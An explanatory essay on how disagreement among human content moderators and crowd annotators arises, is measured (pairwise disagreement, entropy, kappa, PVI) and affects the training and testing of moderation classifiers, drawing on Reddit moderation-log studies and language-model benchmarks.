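# Disagreement among human moderators as a signal for content-moderation classifiers

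## How moderators' decisions become labels for a classifier

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments may stay on an online platform. Moderators, the volunteers or employees who enforce the rules of a community or platform, make some of these decisions. Software makes many of the others, and on most large platforms it reviews posts first. Much of this software consists of classifiers, programs that take in a post and output a verdict or a score, such as a 70% chance that the post breaks a rule. Most classifiers learn from examples. Engineers collect posts that people have already made decisions about, then adjust the program until its outputs match those decisions as closely as possible.

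This method needs one correct label for every example. But moderators who apply the same rule to the same comment often decide differently, and so do the people whom researchers pay to label comments. Engineers have usually kept one decision per comment and discarded the rest. Researchers are increasingly studying what the disagreement measures and whether keeping it improves a classifier. The answers depend largely on whether and how disagreement gets into the data.

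### One comment, from report to test item

Reddit is made up of communities called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators. Suppose a subreddit has the rule "Don't be rude to other users", and someone arguing about a news story writes, "Did you even read the article, or do you just like typing?" If another user reports the comment, it goes to a moderation queue. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) explains that the same queue also collects content caught by Reddit's filters and by AutoModerator, a pattern-matching bot.

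One moderator opens the case, which now consists of the comment and its context, finds the comment rude and removes it. Usually nothing further happens. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, interviewed eight Reddit moderators, five of whom remembered asking a colleague for a second opinion through a side channel such as the chat service Discord. If the colleague answers "I'd have left it up", that opinion is recorded only in the chat. If the moderator never asks, the colleague may never learn about the decision. One interviewee said of such decisions that "very rarely are the other moderators going to even be aware of it".

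When a Reddit moderator removes a comment, the moderation log records the comment, the moderator and the action "remove", and this recorded decision is the label. A second opinion appears in the log only if somebody acts on it. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), a study of 4.3 million log entries from 24 subreddits, describes a comment that AutoModerator removed because of a word filter, a human moderator restored, and a second human removed again. The log kept all three actions, but the researchers needed one answer per case to test language models, so they used the last action because it was the one that stood on the site. Reasons are missing even more often. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments in the logs came with a reason that the researchers could interpret.

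Researchers have often had to turn moderators' decisions into training examples without access to the moderation log. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used data from an earlier team, which had saved comments from 100 subreddits as users posted them and checked 24 hours later which ones had been replaced by a "removed" tag. This yielded about 2.8 million removed comments. The 2022 study added an equal number of unmoderated comments from archives and trained 97 classifiers, one per subreddit. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) also uses these removals, which date from 2016 and 2017, as training data.

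In a dataset like this, the comment about the unread article is labeled "remove", with no record of who decided or whether they hesitated. The "keep" label also doesn't distinguish comments that a moderator reviewed and approved from comments that nobody ever reported.

Finally, engineers hold back some examples to test the finished classifier. If the comment is one of them, the test counts "remove" as correct and "keep" as an error, even though the colleague on Discord would have kept the comment.

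### Logs and crowd datasets

Koshy and colleagues describe real moderation logs as "largely singly-labeled", meaning that most cases carry only one moderator's decision. Nobody can tell from such a log which cases were easy and which would have divided the team. But the decisions have authority because the people who made them knew the community, answered for its rules and had the power to enforce them.

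Crowd datasets have the opposite strengths. Researchers pay several crowd annotators, who usually have no standing in any community, to label each comment. One well-known dataset, Civil Comments, contains about two million comments from about 50 English-language news sites. According to its entry in the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, it stores toxicity as the fraction of annotators who called the comment toxic. It therefore preserves the spread, meaning how the decisions on one case divide. But when a comment was a reply, the annotators did not see the comment it answered. An annotator who saw only "Did you even read the article?" could not have known whether the other user had plainly not read it.

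Working tools use both kinds of data. Koshy and colleagues contrast a Discord moderation tool, which relies on a classifier trained on crowd labels, with a Reddit tool trained on past removals. They also mention an intermediate case, in which Wikipedia contributors label examples for the tools their community wants.

Most experiments on disagreement use crowd data because they need several labels per case, but most practical questions are about moderators. A split among ten strangers who have never taken part in a community is weak evidence of how its six moderators would divide, so a finding about one group needs separate support before anyone applies it to the other.

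### Votes, labels and scores

The table below shows eight invented comments, each with ten reviewers. Comment C is the one about the unread article. The classifier flags any comment it scores at 0.5 or above.

| Comment | Votes to remove | Soft label | Majority label | Classifier's score | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | remove | 0.95 | remove |
| B | 9 | 0.9 | remove | 0.80 | remove |
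| C | 6 | 0.6 | remove | 0.45 | keep |
| D | 4 | 0.4 | keep | 0.60 | remove |
| E | 2 | 0.2 | keep | 0.55 | remove |
| F | 1 | 0.1 | keep | 0.20 | keep |
| G | 0 | 0.0 | keep | 0.10 | keep |
| H | 0 | 0.0 | keep | 0.05 | keep |

The soft label is the share of reviewers who chose a given decision, here "remove". The majority label is the decision most of them chose, stored as the only label. A threshold converts the soft label into the majority label. For example, in Hugging Face's *Toxic Conversation*, a version of Civil Comments, a comment counts as toxic when its soft label reaches 0.5. With this threshold, A and C get the same label.

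The usual measures of quality treat the majority label as the truth. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are violations. The classifier flagged four comments, and two were violations, so its precision is 0.50. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flagged, which is two out of three, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low, and here it is 0.57. F1 for the "keep" decisions is 0.67. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.62, and it gives the rare class as much weight as the common one.

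AUROC depends on how the classifier ranks comments, not on the 0.5 threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random violating comment above a random permitted one, so an AUROC of 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means a perfect ranking. The table has 15 pairs of one violating and one permitted comment, and the classifier orders 13 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.87.

Suppose two of the ten reviewers had voted differently on C, making the vote four to remove and six to keep. Its majority label becomes "keep". Recall rises from 0.67 to 1.00, macro-F1 from 0.62 to 0.73 and AUROC from 0.87 to 1.00, although the classifier has not changed. One such flip hardly matters in a test set of thousands, but flips start to matter if a good share of the cases could have gone the other way.

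A single measure is not enough to evaluate a moderation system. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) checked the moderation of the social network Bluesky against their own reading of its policy. On 1,000 random posts, everything Bluesky's system flagged was a violation (precision 1.00), but it missed 88% of violations (recall 0.12), for an F1 of 0.22. The best language model they tried had lower precision (0.55) but much higher recall (0.67), for an F1 of 0.60. Accuracy alone would not have shown these differences. The researchers judged only 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right more than 97% of the time.

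### Two questions that look alike

A six-to-four vote also depends on which question the reviewers thought they were answering. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of labelling. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own view, answering a question such as "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" In prescriptive labelling, they apply a written standard, answering a question such as "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" For the comment about the article, the descriptive question is whether the reviewer finds the comment rude, and the prescriptive one is whether it breaks this community's rule on rudeness. A reviewer can sensibly answer yes to the first and no to the second.

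With descriptive labels, disagreement may simply reflect annotators' differing views, which the labels are meant to capture. Some of it may also come from careless answers, which are hard to identify because there is no official right answer. With prescriptive labels, Röttger and colleagues argue, disagreement means that either annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. They add that guidelines can reduce personal judgment (agreement was far higher under detailed guidelines in their experiment) but never eliminate it, because no guidelines cover every case.

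Disagreement between annotators is least useful in a dataset whose makers never chose between the two questions, because it has no clear meaning there. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that even in careful prescriptive work, annotators rarely note which guideline they applied, so a researcher who finds a disagreement cannot trace it to a particular sentence in the guidelines.

Moderation logs vary in how prescriptive they are, even though moderators are supposed to enforce rules. Koshy and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which a new moderator's only instruction was to do whatever seemed to make the community better. That moderator's removals are personal judgments with official force. Crowd labels of toxicity often lean towards the descriptive. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, which documents a widely used toxicity classifier, defines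 a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Annotators have to imagine who might leave, and different annotators will imagine different people.

### Three readings of a split

The four reviewers who voted to keep the comment may have misread it, been tired, or clicked the wrong button. Errors like these are called label noise: labels that differ from what the same person would decide on careful reflection. If the disagreement is noise, the way to reduce it is better training and more votes, and the majority label is the best estimate of the truth. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile reject this view in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, but they describe it as standard in machine learning and trace it to a trust in collective intelligence, the idea that many people judge better than one.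 Majority voting is also the quickest and cheapest way to get a single label. If the view is correct, many of the dissenters should change their answer when they see the comment again.

Cabitza and colleagues hold that people can differ without anyone being wrong. If so, dissenters should give the same answer when asked a second time. A question like "is this rude?" may have no single correct answer, and a majority label can then misrepresent nearly everyone. They cite a radiology study in which 13 experts read 427 images and none agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time. Their position, perspectivism, has a weak version, which gathers many views but may still merge them into one label, and a strong version, which keeps them all through training and testing. A platform must still either remove the comment or leave it up. Mitchell Gordon, a computer scientist at Stanford quoted in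 Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), accepts this and argues that platforms should at least choose knowingly whom to disappoint.

Moderators may also disagree because the rule is ambiguous. "Don't be rude" leaves unclear whether sarcasm about someone's reading habits counts, so two careful moderators can reach opposite decisions. The remedy for rule ambiguity is to rewrite the rule. Röttger and colleagues take this view of prescriptive labelling, where they call disagreement a "call to action". Three of the eight moderators whom Koshy and colleagues interviewed also said that catching disagreements could lead to changes in policy. If they are right, disagreements should cluster around particular wordings and decrease once someone clarifies those wordings.

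Mistakes, vague rules and differing views about what is rude can all cause disagreement in the same log, each on different comments. Fixing one cause can hide another. A majority vote that removes mistakes also removes the evidence that a rule is vague, and a clearer rule can produce agreement among moderators who still differ about what is rude.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Much of this may seem to be a problem for an older technology. A traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from labelled examples, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). A large language model can read the policy itself. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that content C violates policy P, given both in the prompt. A platform can then change a rule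 by editing a sentence instead of retraining a model, as Neumann, Turk and colleagues observe in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026). The older tools are being replaced. Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026, and *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, cites advances in AI and falling demand for such a standalone tool.

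These policy-reading models need far fewer training labels from each platform that uses them, though OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Someone also still has to decide which answers are right. OpenAI built its system by rewarding a model for matching the correct judgments of human experts, and it tests the released models against a "golden set" of labels. If the experts split six to four on a comment, somebody has to choose which answer earns the reward. CoPE, a smaller policy-reading model, was trained only on policies clear enough to give one correct answer per case. In the Bluesky test by Majumdar and colleagues, two of the paper's authors judged every post and a third settled disagreements, so a vote among at most three people decided the benchmark's correct answers.

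*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that compares a new post with a library of 40,000 past cases and takes a vote among the labels of the most similar ones. A policy change then requires relabelling cases in the library, but no retraining. However, each case has only one label, so a person's doubts about it can be lost, just as they are in a log. Lu, Li and colleagues say they avoided prompts partly because a language model can return different verdicts on the same borderline post when someone runs the same prompt twice.

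Two models can also disagree with each other in ways familiar to moderators. Majumdar and colleagues gave two models Bluesky's full policy and found that when one labelled a post "rude", the other often labelled it safe. The first tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while the second tended to cite the exceptions. More capable models may well disagree less, but they can't determine what a community meant by a rule if its own moderators interpret it in two ways. Such ambiguous cases make up a growing share of those that still reach people. Neumann and colleagues describe human moderators as mostly reviewing edge cases and appeals and, increasingly, labelling training data.

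## How often moderators disagree, and whether disputed cases are harder

Published rates of disagreement over online comments range from 13% to 85%. Most of that range comes from differences in who reviewed the comments, how researchers chose them and what counted as a disagreement, so the rates are hard to compare without some arithmetic.

### Measuring a split

One simple measure of the spread on a case is the chance that two of its reviewers, picked at random, took opposite decisions. If k of n reviewers voted to remove the comment, this pairwise disagreement is

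D = 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1))

D is the number of pairs with one vote each way, k(n − k), divided by the number of possible pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Comment C in the earlier table had six votes to remove and four to keep. That makes 24 opposed pairs out of 45, so D is 0.53. A nine-to-one vote gives 0.20 and a unanimous vote gives 0. The average over all eight comments in that table is 0.23, so two random reviewers of a random comment would disagree 23% of the time.

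Entropy measures how uncertain someone would be about the vote of a randomly chosen reviewer. If p is the soft label, k/n, then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits for a unanimous vote and 1 bit for an even split. It is 0.97 bits for Comment C, which split six to four, and 0.47 bits for a nine-to-one vote. Entropy gives more weight to a lone dissenter than pairwise disagreement does. A nine-to-one vote has almost half the entropy of a six-to-four vote, but less than 40% of its pairwise disagreement.

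Neither measure takes into account how often people would agree by luck. If moderators keep nearly everything, two of them will agree most of the time even if neither reads the comments. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is 1 minus the average pairwise disagreement. Chance agreement is q² + (1 − q)², where q is the share of all votes that are removals. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than random voting would produce. In the earlier table, 32 of the 80 votes are removals, so q is 0.4 and chance agreement is 0.52. Observed agreement is 0.772, so kappa is about 0.53.

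*Understanding Human and Predictive Moderation of Online Science Discourse* (Lucas, Alm and Bailey, 2019) combined a survey of moderators with a task in which they labelled forum comments. Koshy and colleagues report in *Venire* that two moderators disagreed on 23% of the 222 comments that received two labels, with a kappa of 0.46. Observed agreement was therefore 0.77, and chance agreement must have been about 0.57, because (0.77 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) is roughly 0.46. If the moderators chose between two options, this implies that the less common option made up about 31% of the labels.

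Suppose a different team reviews an ordinary stream of comments, in which only 5% of decisions are removals. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905. If this team disagrees on 5% of cases, its kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. This is almost the same as the kappa for the science moderators, who disagreed on nearly a quarter of their comments, because most of the invented team's agreement is on comments that nobody would remove.

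The percentage of cases on which moderators disagree is the right measure for estimating how many users will get an inconsistent decision, but judging whether moderators share an understanding of a rule requires kappa or a similar statistic. A percentage from a sample with a high proportion of removed comments doesn't apply to a whole community. If only 5% of decisions are removals, pairs of moderators can disagree on at most 10% of cases, which would happen only if every vote to remove were paired with a vote to keep.

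### How many reviewers it takes to see a split

Most studies collect only a few decisions per case, and a small panel can easily miss a real division. If moderators are evenly divided on a comment, three randomly chosen moderators will all vote the same way a quarter of the time (a one-in-eight chance that all three remove it, plus the same chance that all three keep it). The table gives the chance of a unanimous vote for other divisions and panel sizes.

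| How the wider group divides | 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 60–40 | 52% | 28% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 80–20 | 68% | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 90–10 | 82% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

These figures assume a large pool of reviewers who vote independently. Panels drawn from small teams reveal disagreement a little more often. If a team of six is split three to three, a panel of three picked at random from it would be unanimous 10% of the time, because only two of the other five reviewers agree with the first one picked.

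Small panels are still good enough for estimating average disagreement. For an evenly divided comment, a three-person panel has a D of 0 a quarter of the time and 0.67 the rest of the time. The average is 0.5, which is the true value. Entropy, by contrast, averages 0.69 bits over such panels, although its true value is 1. Two decisions per case are therefore enough to estimate how often a team disagrees, given enough cases, but not to reliably identify which cases divide it.

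The share of cases that look disputed also depends on panel size. Two reviewers per comment would disagree on an average of 23% of the eight comments in the earlier table. With ten reviewers, five of the eight (63%) have at least one dissenter, even though the comments and reviewers haven't changed. A claim that some percentage of posts "caused disagreement" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people reviewed each post.

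In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues ran a pilot to find out how many crowd annotators they needed per comment. Ten people rated each of 200 comments, and the researchers tracked the share who found a comment at least moderately toxic. After two ratings, that share had settled to within 10% of its final value for 37% of the comments. After five ratings, it had settled for 78%, and the researchers chose five. The test somewhat overstates how quickly the share settles, because the final value includes the early ratings.

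### Audits of Reddit moderators

*Venire* counts only two studies that directly measured how often moderators disagree with one another, both on Reddit, including one by Lucas and colleagues. Lucas's 2019 thesis on the same subject, *Understanding prediction of low-quality comments in online science discourse*, describes the setting as Reddit's science community, which moderators hold to a high standard of scientific content. A disagreement rate of 23% across 222 comments is compatible with a true rate of about 18% to 29%.

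The other study concerns r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, asked four of its 19 moderators to mark which rule, if any, each of 134 old comments broke. Two of the four labelled each comment, and they could see the comment it replied to and the original post, which is more context than many crowd annotators get.

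The paper gives two figures for how often the moderators disagreed, 14% in its results section and 16% in its discussion, which is partly why later readers have had trouble with the result. *Venire*, which shares several authors with the paper, cites 16% in its introduction and 13% in its background section. On 134 comments, the difference between 13% and 16% is about four comments. Sampling error is a bigger problem, because even in a random sample of that size, an observed rate of 14% would be compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 21%.

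The researchers also chose comments with varied histories rather than sampling at random. They took 20 that nobody had reported or removed and, for each of the five rules, a few of each of four kinds: reported and removed, removed without a report, reported under the wrong rule, and reported but not removed. They gave each moderator some comments that the same moderator had reviewed before. Removed and reported comments were far more common in the sample than in ordinary traffic, which probably raised the disagreement rate. Koshy and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

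The four moderators' answers also differed from the original decision on the site 26% of the time, much more often than they differed from each other. This may be partly because any of the 19 moderators could have made the original decision, and the whole team may vary more than the four volunteers do. Some of the 26% may also not be disagreement, because the survey asked moderators only whether a comment broke a rule, while on the site they also decide what to do about it. For the rule on misusing "deltas", the points users award when a comment changes their mind, moderators tend to warn first, so a comment can break the rule and stay up.

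*Venire* gives a similar figure, 28%, for the science moderators, though it seems to have swapped the two studies' sample sizes. It lists the 134 comments under the science study and 1,020 labels on 798 comments under r/ChangeMyView. The larger numbers match the science study, because its 222 comments with two labels and 576 with one add up to 798 comments and 1,020 labels.

An older study of the technology news site Slashdot found more agreement. According to Koshy and colleagues, moderators there reviewed one another's decisions and judged 92% of them fair. But a moderator can consider a decision fair even if they would have decided differently, and the reviewers already knew the original decision.

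On the same 134 comments, pairs of r/ChangeMyView users disagreed 28% of the time, twice as often as pairs of moderators did, although the two groups saw slightly different interfaces. Across the whole user survey, which mostly covered reported comments, they disagreed 30% of the time. For comments reported as rude or hostile, the most common result was that one user would remove the comment and the other would not.

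Kumar and colleagues paid 17,280 crowd annotators in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". On 85% of the comments, the five raters did not all give the same rating. This includes disagreements between "not at all" and "slightly" toxic, which might make no difference to a moderator. Only 7.5% of comments had a variance of 3 or more, which on this scale requires the raters to split into something close to two opposed groups.

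The researchers also deliberately looked for contested comments. In a pilot, raters agreed 90% of the time on comments that Perspective API scored as least toxic, but only about 65% of the time on some of those scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The final dataset drew half its comments from that middle range and just 5% from the lowest scores. This was sensible for studying disagreement, but the resulting rate doesn't describe ordinary comments, let alone how a moderation team would disagree about them.

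### Disputes in five years of moderation logs

An audit estimates how often two moderators would disagree if both reviewed the same comment. A log shows disagreement only when a second moderator changed a colleague's decision, but it covers far more real decisions than any audit could.

Alipour and colleagues studied five years of logs from 24 subreddits, containing 4,272,178 removals and approvals by 850 accounts. They classed 67 accounts as bots based on words such as "auto" or "bot" in the account names, and these bots took 44% of the actions. They counted a case as part of the "gray area" if at least two accounts took conflicting actions on it.

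The study's headline finding is that moderators dispute one in seven cases. That figure comes from dividing 578,251 by 4,272,178 to get 13.5%, which the paper describes as a share of actions. If that description is right, the 578,251 actions belong to at most about 289,000 cases, because every disputed case involves at least two actions. The logs cover 3.7 million comments, so at most 8% of cases, or about one in 13, were disputed.

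Many of these disputes involved bots. The researchers report that 46% of gray-area actions belong to cases with at least one bot. But when they sorted disputes by who acted first and last, 87% began with a bot and ended with a human, and only 8% began and ended with a human. They don't explain how both figures can be true. The discrepancy matters if "moderator" means a person, because disputes among humans account for about 7% of all logged actions on the first count and roughly 1% on the second.

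In the typical bot dispute, a bot removes a comment and a human restores it. This was the pattern in 93% of the sequences that ran from bot to human. Among disputed cases, 95% of bots' first actions were removals, while 69% of humans' first actions were approvals. Some removals took no difficult judgment to reverse. For example, AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". It removed another whose author joked about being a "europoor", a word on its racism list.

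Alipour and colleagues call this overmoderation by bots, and the mistaken removals did affect users until someone noticed them. But moderators may have planned for some of the reversals. One disputed comment was an automatic notice from a subreddit whose moderators had set the spam filter to catch every comment. A human who approves a comment there is releasing it from a queue, not overruling anyone. Almost 40% of comments entered the logs because moderators had put an entire thread under review, and restoring a thread afterwards can also look like hundreds of disagreements.

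When human moderators disagreed, the researchers compared how long each had been a moderator. Across 11,587 pairs of conflicting actions, the moderator who reversed a decision had served 51 days longer, on average, than the one who made it (95% confidence interval: 37 to 65 days). The researchers see this as a "hierarchy of competence", in which experts correct novices. That may be part of the explanation, but the logs contain no independent correct answers, so the same gap would appear if senior moderators felt freer to overrule people. The gap is also modest, given that moderators' starting dates go back to 2012, and the researchers could find these dates for only 60% of the humans. Because the study treats the last action as correct, its labels match the more senior moderator's decision slightly more often, whatever the reason for the gap.

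Moderators disagreed more about some kinds of rules than others. The researchers grouped 29,000 different written reasons into categories, leaving out actions on whole threads. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only about 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech (9% of disputed cases), brigading (8%), harassment (7%) and suicide (1.5%) were also more common among disputed cases. In brigading, users of one subreddit go to another to sway its discussions, so a moderator has to guess why a commenter came. Formatting rules, such as those on title length, made up 11% of undisputed cases and rarely caused disagreement.

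Vague or sensitive rules may cause disagreement, but only about a sixth of the comments came with a usable reason. Many of those reasons came from bots, so a category can rank high for disputes because its keyword filter is crude. Spam filters also rely on keywords, but humans seldom reversed those filters' decisions. The pattern also varied by community. In the gaming subreddit r/KotakuInAction, 61% of the cases under rules about content were disputed, although most subreddits had few disputes in that category.

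The researchers also looked at the text of the disputed comments, because most had no reason attached. One of the seven themes they found was complaints about moderation, in which users criticized a removal, questioned the moderators' motives or suspected a hidden ban. Moderators who review such comments are judging criticism of their own team. Some may see a rule violation where others see a fair complaint, even if the wording is clear.

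### Whether disputed cases are harder

Many proposals for using disagreement assume that cases with more disagreement are harder. Alipour and colleagues tested a version of this idea by measuring how well a comment's text predicts the final decision. They drew 1,000 cases from each subreddit, half disputed and half undisputed, with equal numbers of removals and approvals in each half. They trained a classifier, RoBERTa-large, on four fifths of the sample at a time and applied it to the remaining fifth, so that it never scored a comment it had been trained on.

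Their measure, pointwise V-information or PVI, compares the classifier's prediction with a guess made without reading the comment:

PVI = log₂ p(decision | text) − log₂ p(decision)

Half the final decisions were removals, so a blind guess, made without the text, gives either decision a probability of about 0.5. If the classifier gives the actual decision a probability of 0.8 after reading the comment, PVI is log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5, or 0.68 bits. PVI is 0 if that probability is 0.5, because the text has added nothing, and negative if it is lower, because the text was misleading. One moderator removed the comment "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment". The classifier had put the chance of removal at about 7%, giving a PVI of −2.89. The comment contains no apparent offence, so the reason for removal probably lay in the surrounding conversation.

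The results support the assumption only for disputes among humans. These cases had lower PVI than cases humans had decided without dispute at almost every point of the distribution, so their text was a poorer guide to the outcome. Disputes that involved a bot had higher PVI than those undisputed human cases. A human who reverses a bad keyword match usually has an easy decision to make, and it can be predicted from the text. Undisputed cases that involved a bot were about as hard to predict as disputes among humans.

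That last group shows how PVI differs from difficulty in the everyday sense. Some of the recorded removals had to do with the age of a user's account or a low karma score (Reddit's tally of votes on a user's contributions). A bot can easily apply such a rule, but a classifier that receives only the comment's text can't predict the removal.

The result for humans is also partly circular. When human moderators disagree about a case, at least one of them made the decision that the study counts as wrong. A classifier that predicts that decision gets a low score, even though a moderator agreed with it. PVI would probably be lower in these cases even if the comments were no harder than others, for example if the first moderator had clicked the wrong button. Only asking the same moderator again would reveal such slips.

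The mix of removals and approvals in each group may also matter. The researchers balanced the two decisions across all disputed cases and across all undisputed cases, but not within the four smaller groups. Humans usually resolve bot disputes by approving the comment, so those cases probably contain a majority of approvals, which would leave human disputes with a majority of removals. Undisputed bot cases are probably mostly removals too. If so, both of the hard groups lean towards removal, and they could seem harder partly because the classifier is worse at predicting removals.

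Six language models showed the same divide, each scoring higher on undisputed human cases and on disputes with a bot than on the other two groups. Each model received the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The scores are macro-F1, for which random guessing on a balanced set gives about 0.5.

| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed, with a bot | Disputed, humans only | Undisputed, with a bot |
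|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The models scored 0.06 to 0.21 lower on cases that human moderators disputed, but their scores were poor even on undisputed cases. A model that scores only 0.61 on undisputed cases has a more basic problem than difficulty with contested judgments, most likely a lack of context. The models did not see the post or the comment being answered, and a written rule may not match what a community's moderators do. In a further analysis of disputed cases, Alipour and colleagues found that Llama 70B's baseline chance of matching a human moderator's action ranged from about 46% to 60% across typical communities. It matched experienced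 moderators slightly more often than new ones, but clear text improved its chance of a match considerably more than moderator experience did.

In the published abstract, Alipour and colleagues conclude from these results that "Focusing on improving these models is unpromising". They have a point about cases where moderators disagree with each other. The correct answer in those cases is whatever the last moderator did, and however well a model reads comments, it can't tell from them which moderator acted last. For all other cases, the conclusion goes too far. The six models were mostly small or cheap, none was given the thread, and much more capable models have since appeared. Current models with full context could well narrow the gap on cases that are hard because information is missing, and testing them would give a better idea of how much difficulty remains.

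The logs are limited to subreddits that volunteered to publish their moderation, mostly political or controversial ones such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. Each subreddit also needed at least 250 disputed cases of each outcome, which excludes communities that are small or have few disputes. The researchers dropped everything after November 30, 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, so that language models would not affect the results. Keyword bots caused many of the disputes in these logs, and moderators can now have a language model apply a policy instead, so today's mix of disputes may be quite different.

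### Decision time as a separate measure

A better test of whether disagreement tracks difficulty would measure difficulty independently of disagreement. One candidate measure is the time people take to decide, which Davidson (2026) recorded in an experiment reported in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and picked the post in each pair that was more likely to violate a hate speech policy modelled on that of X (formerly Twitter). The posts varied in the slur they contained, if any, and in details such as the topic, replies and number of likes.

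Davidson controlled the difficulty of a choice by pairing posts according to the slurs they contained. If one post contains a racist slur and the other contains none, a reader can decide on that basis and ignore the rest. If both contain the same slur, the reader has to look for some other difference. People took about 31% longer when the slurs were the same. When neither post contained a slur, they took 69% longer than when a post with a racist slur appeared next to a post without one. Because the difficulty came from the pairing, this result can't be an artefact of who happened to disagree with whom.

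Six AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer showed the same tendency, writing 51% to 306% more when the slurs matched. Averaged over each combination of slurs, the length of a model's reasoning correlated closely with human decision time (0.85 to 0.93), but for individual decisions the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19. One slow decision is weak evidence about a post, because the person may have been distracted or may read slowly.

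The participants were survey respondents, not moderators, and they chose the worse of two posts rather than deciding whether one post may stay. The study also measured decision time, not disagreement. It is reasonable to expect slow decisions to be disputed more often, since a choice between closely matched options should both take longer and be likely to divide people, but either can happen without the other. One moderator may be sure that "do you just like typing?" is an insult while another is equally sure that it is harmless teasing, so they would disagree even though both decided in seconds. A comment with a long quotation and an obscure reference might take both of them a minute and lead them to the same answer.

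Decision time would still have a practical advantage in a log where each comment was labelled by only one moderator, because it can be recorded without a second. Relying on it there would first require checking whether moderators disagree more often about comments they decide slowly.

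## Separating mistakes from real differences of judgment

Suppose ten moderators review a comment and eight vote to remove it. The other two may have misread an obvious violation, or they may have read the comment carefully but understood the rule differently from the other eight. These situations call for different remedies, but they produce the same vote count.

Collecting more votes doesn't show whether dissenting votes are mistakes or real differences of judgment. If every reviewer misjudges a certain kind of comment one time in five, a thousand reviewers will split about 800 to 200, just as they would if a fifth of them sincerely disagreed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research on language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings and noise alone could not explain it. But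 persistence by itself doesn't rule out mistakes, because a steady error rate also produces a steady share of dissenting votes.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness or a misunderstood instruction. The paper cites an analysis of two datasets that record which AI responses people prefer. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and the analysts attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. Mistakes may well make up a larger share of moderators' disagreements, because applying a rule leaves less to taste than choosing a favourite response does.

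### Three kinds of inconsistency

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) distinguish three kinds of inconsistency in *Noise*, a book about variability in professional judgment. A strategy+business review of the book, *How noisy is your company?* (2021), briefly defines them. Level noise is variation in people's average responses. For example, one moderator may remove 12% of the comments they review while a colleague removes 6% of a similar set. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases. Two moderators may both remove 8% of comments but choose different ones, because one minds swearing and the other condescension. Occasion noise is variation within one person. A moderator may remove "do you just like typing?" late on Monday when they would have kept it on Tuesday morning.

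Organizations tend to underestimate all three. According to strategy+business, two of the book's authors had underwriters at an insurance company price identical policies and found a median difference of 55%. When the authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much expert judgments would vary, the median answer was 10%. Organizations usually give each case to one person, as most moderation teams do, so few notice the variation. The book recommends a noise audit, in which several people judge the same cases independently. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) uses the method to compare classifiers instead of people.

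Of the three kinds of noise, only occasion noise clearly counts as label noise, since a strict moderator is still strict after reconsidering a post. Kahneman and colleagues tentatively suggest that occasion noise is often a small share of total noise and that stable pattern noise is usually the largest. If this is true of moderators, most of their disagreements would remain after they reviewed the same posts again.

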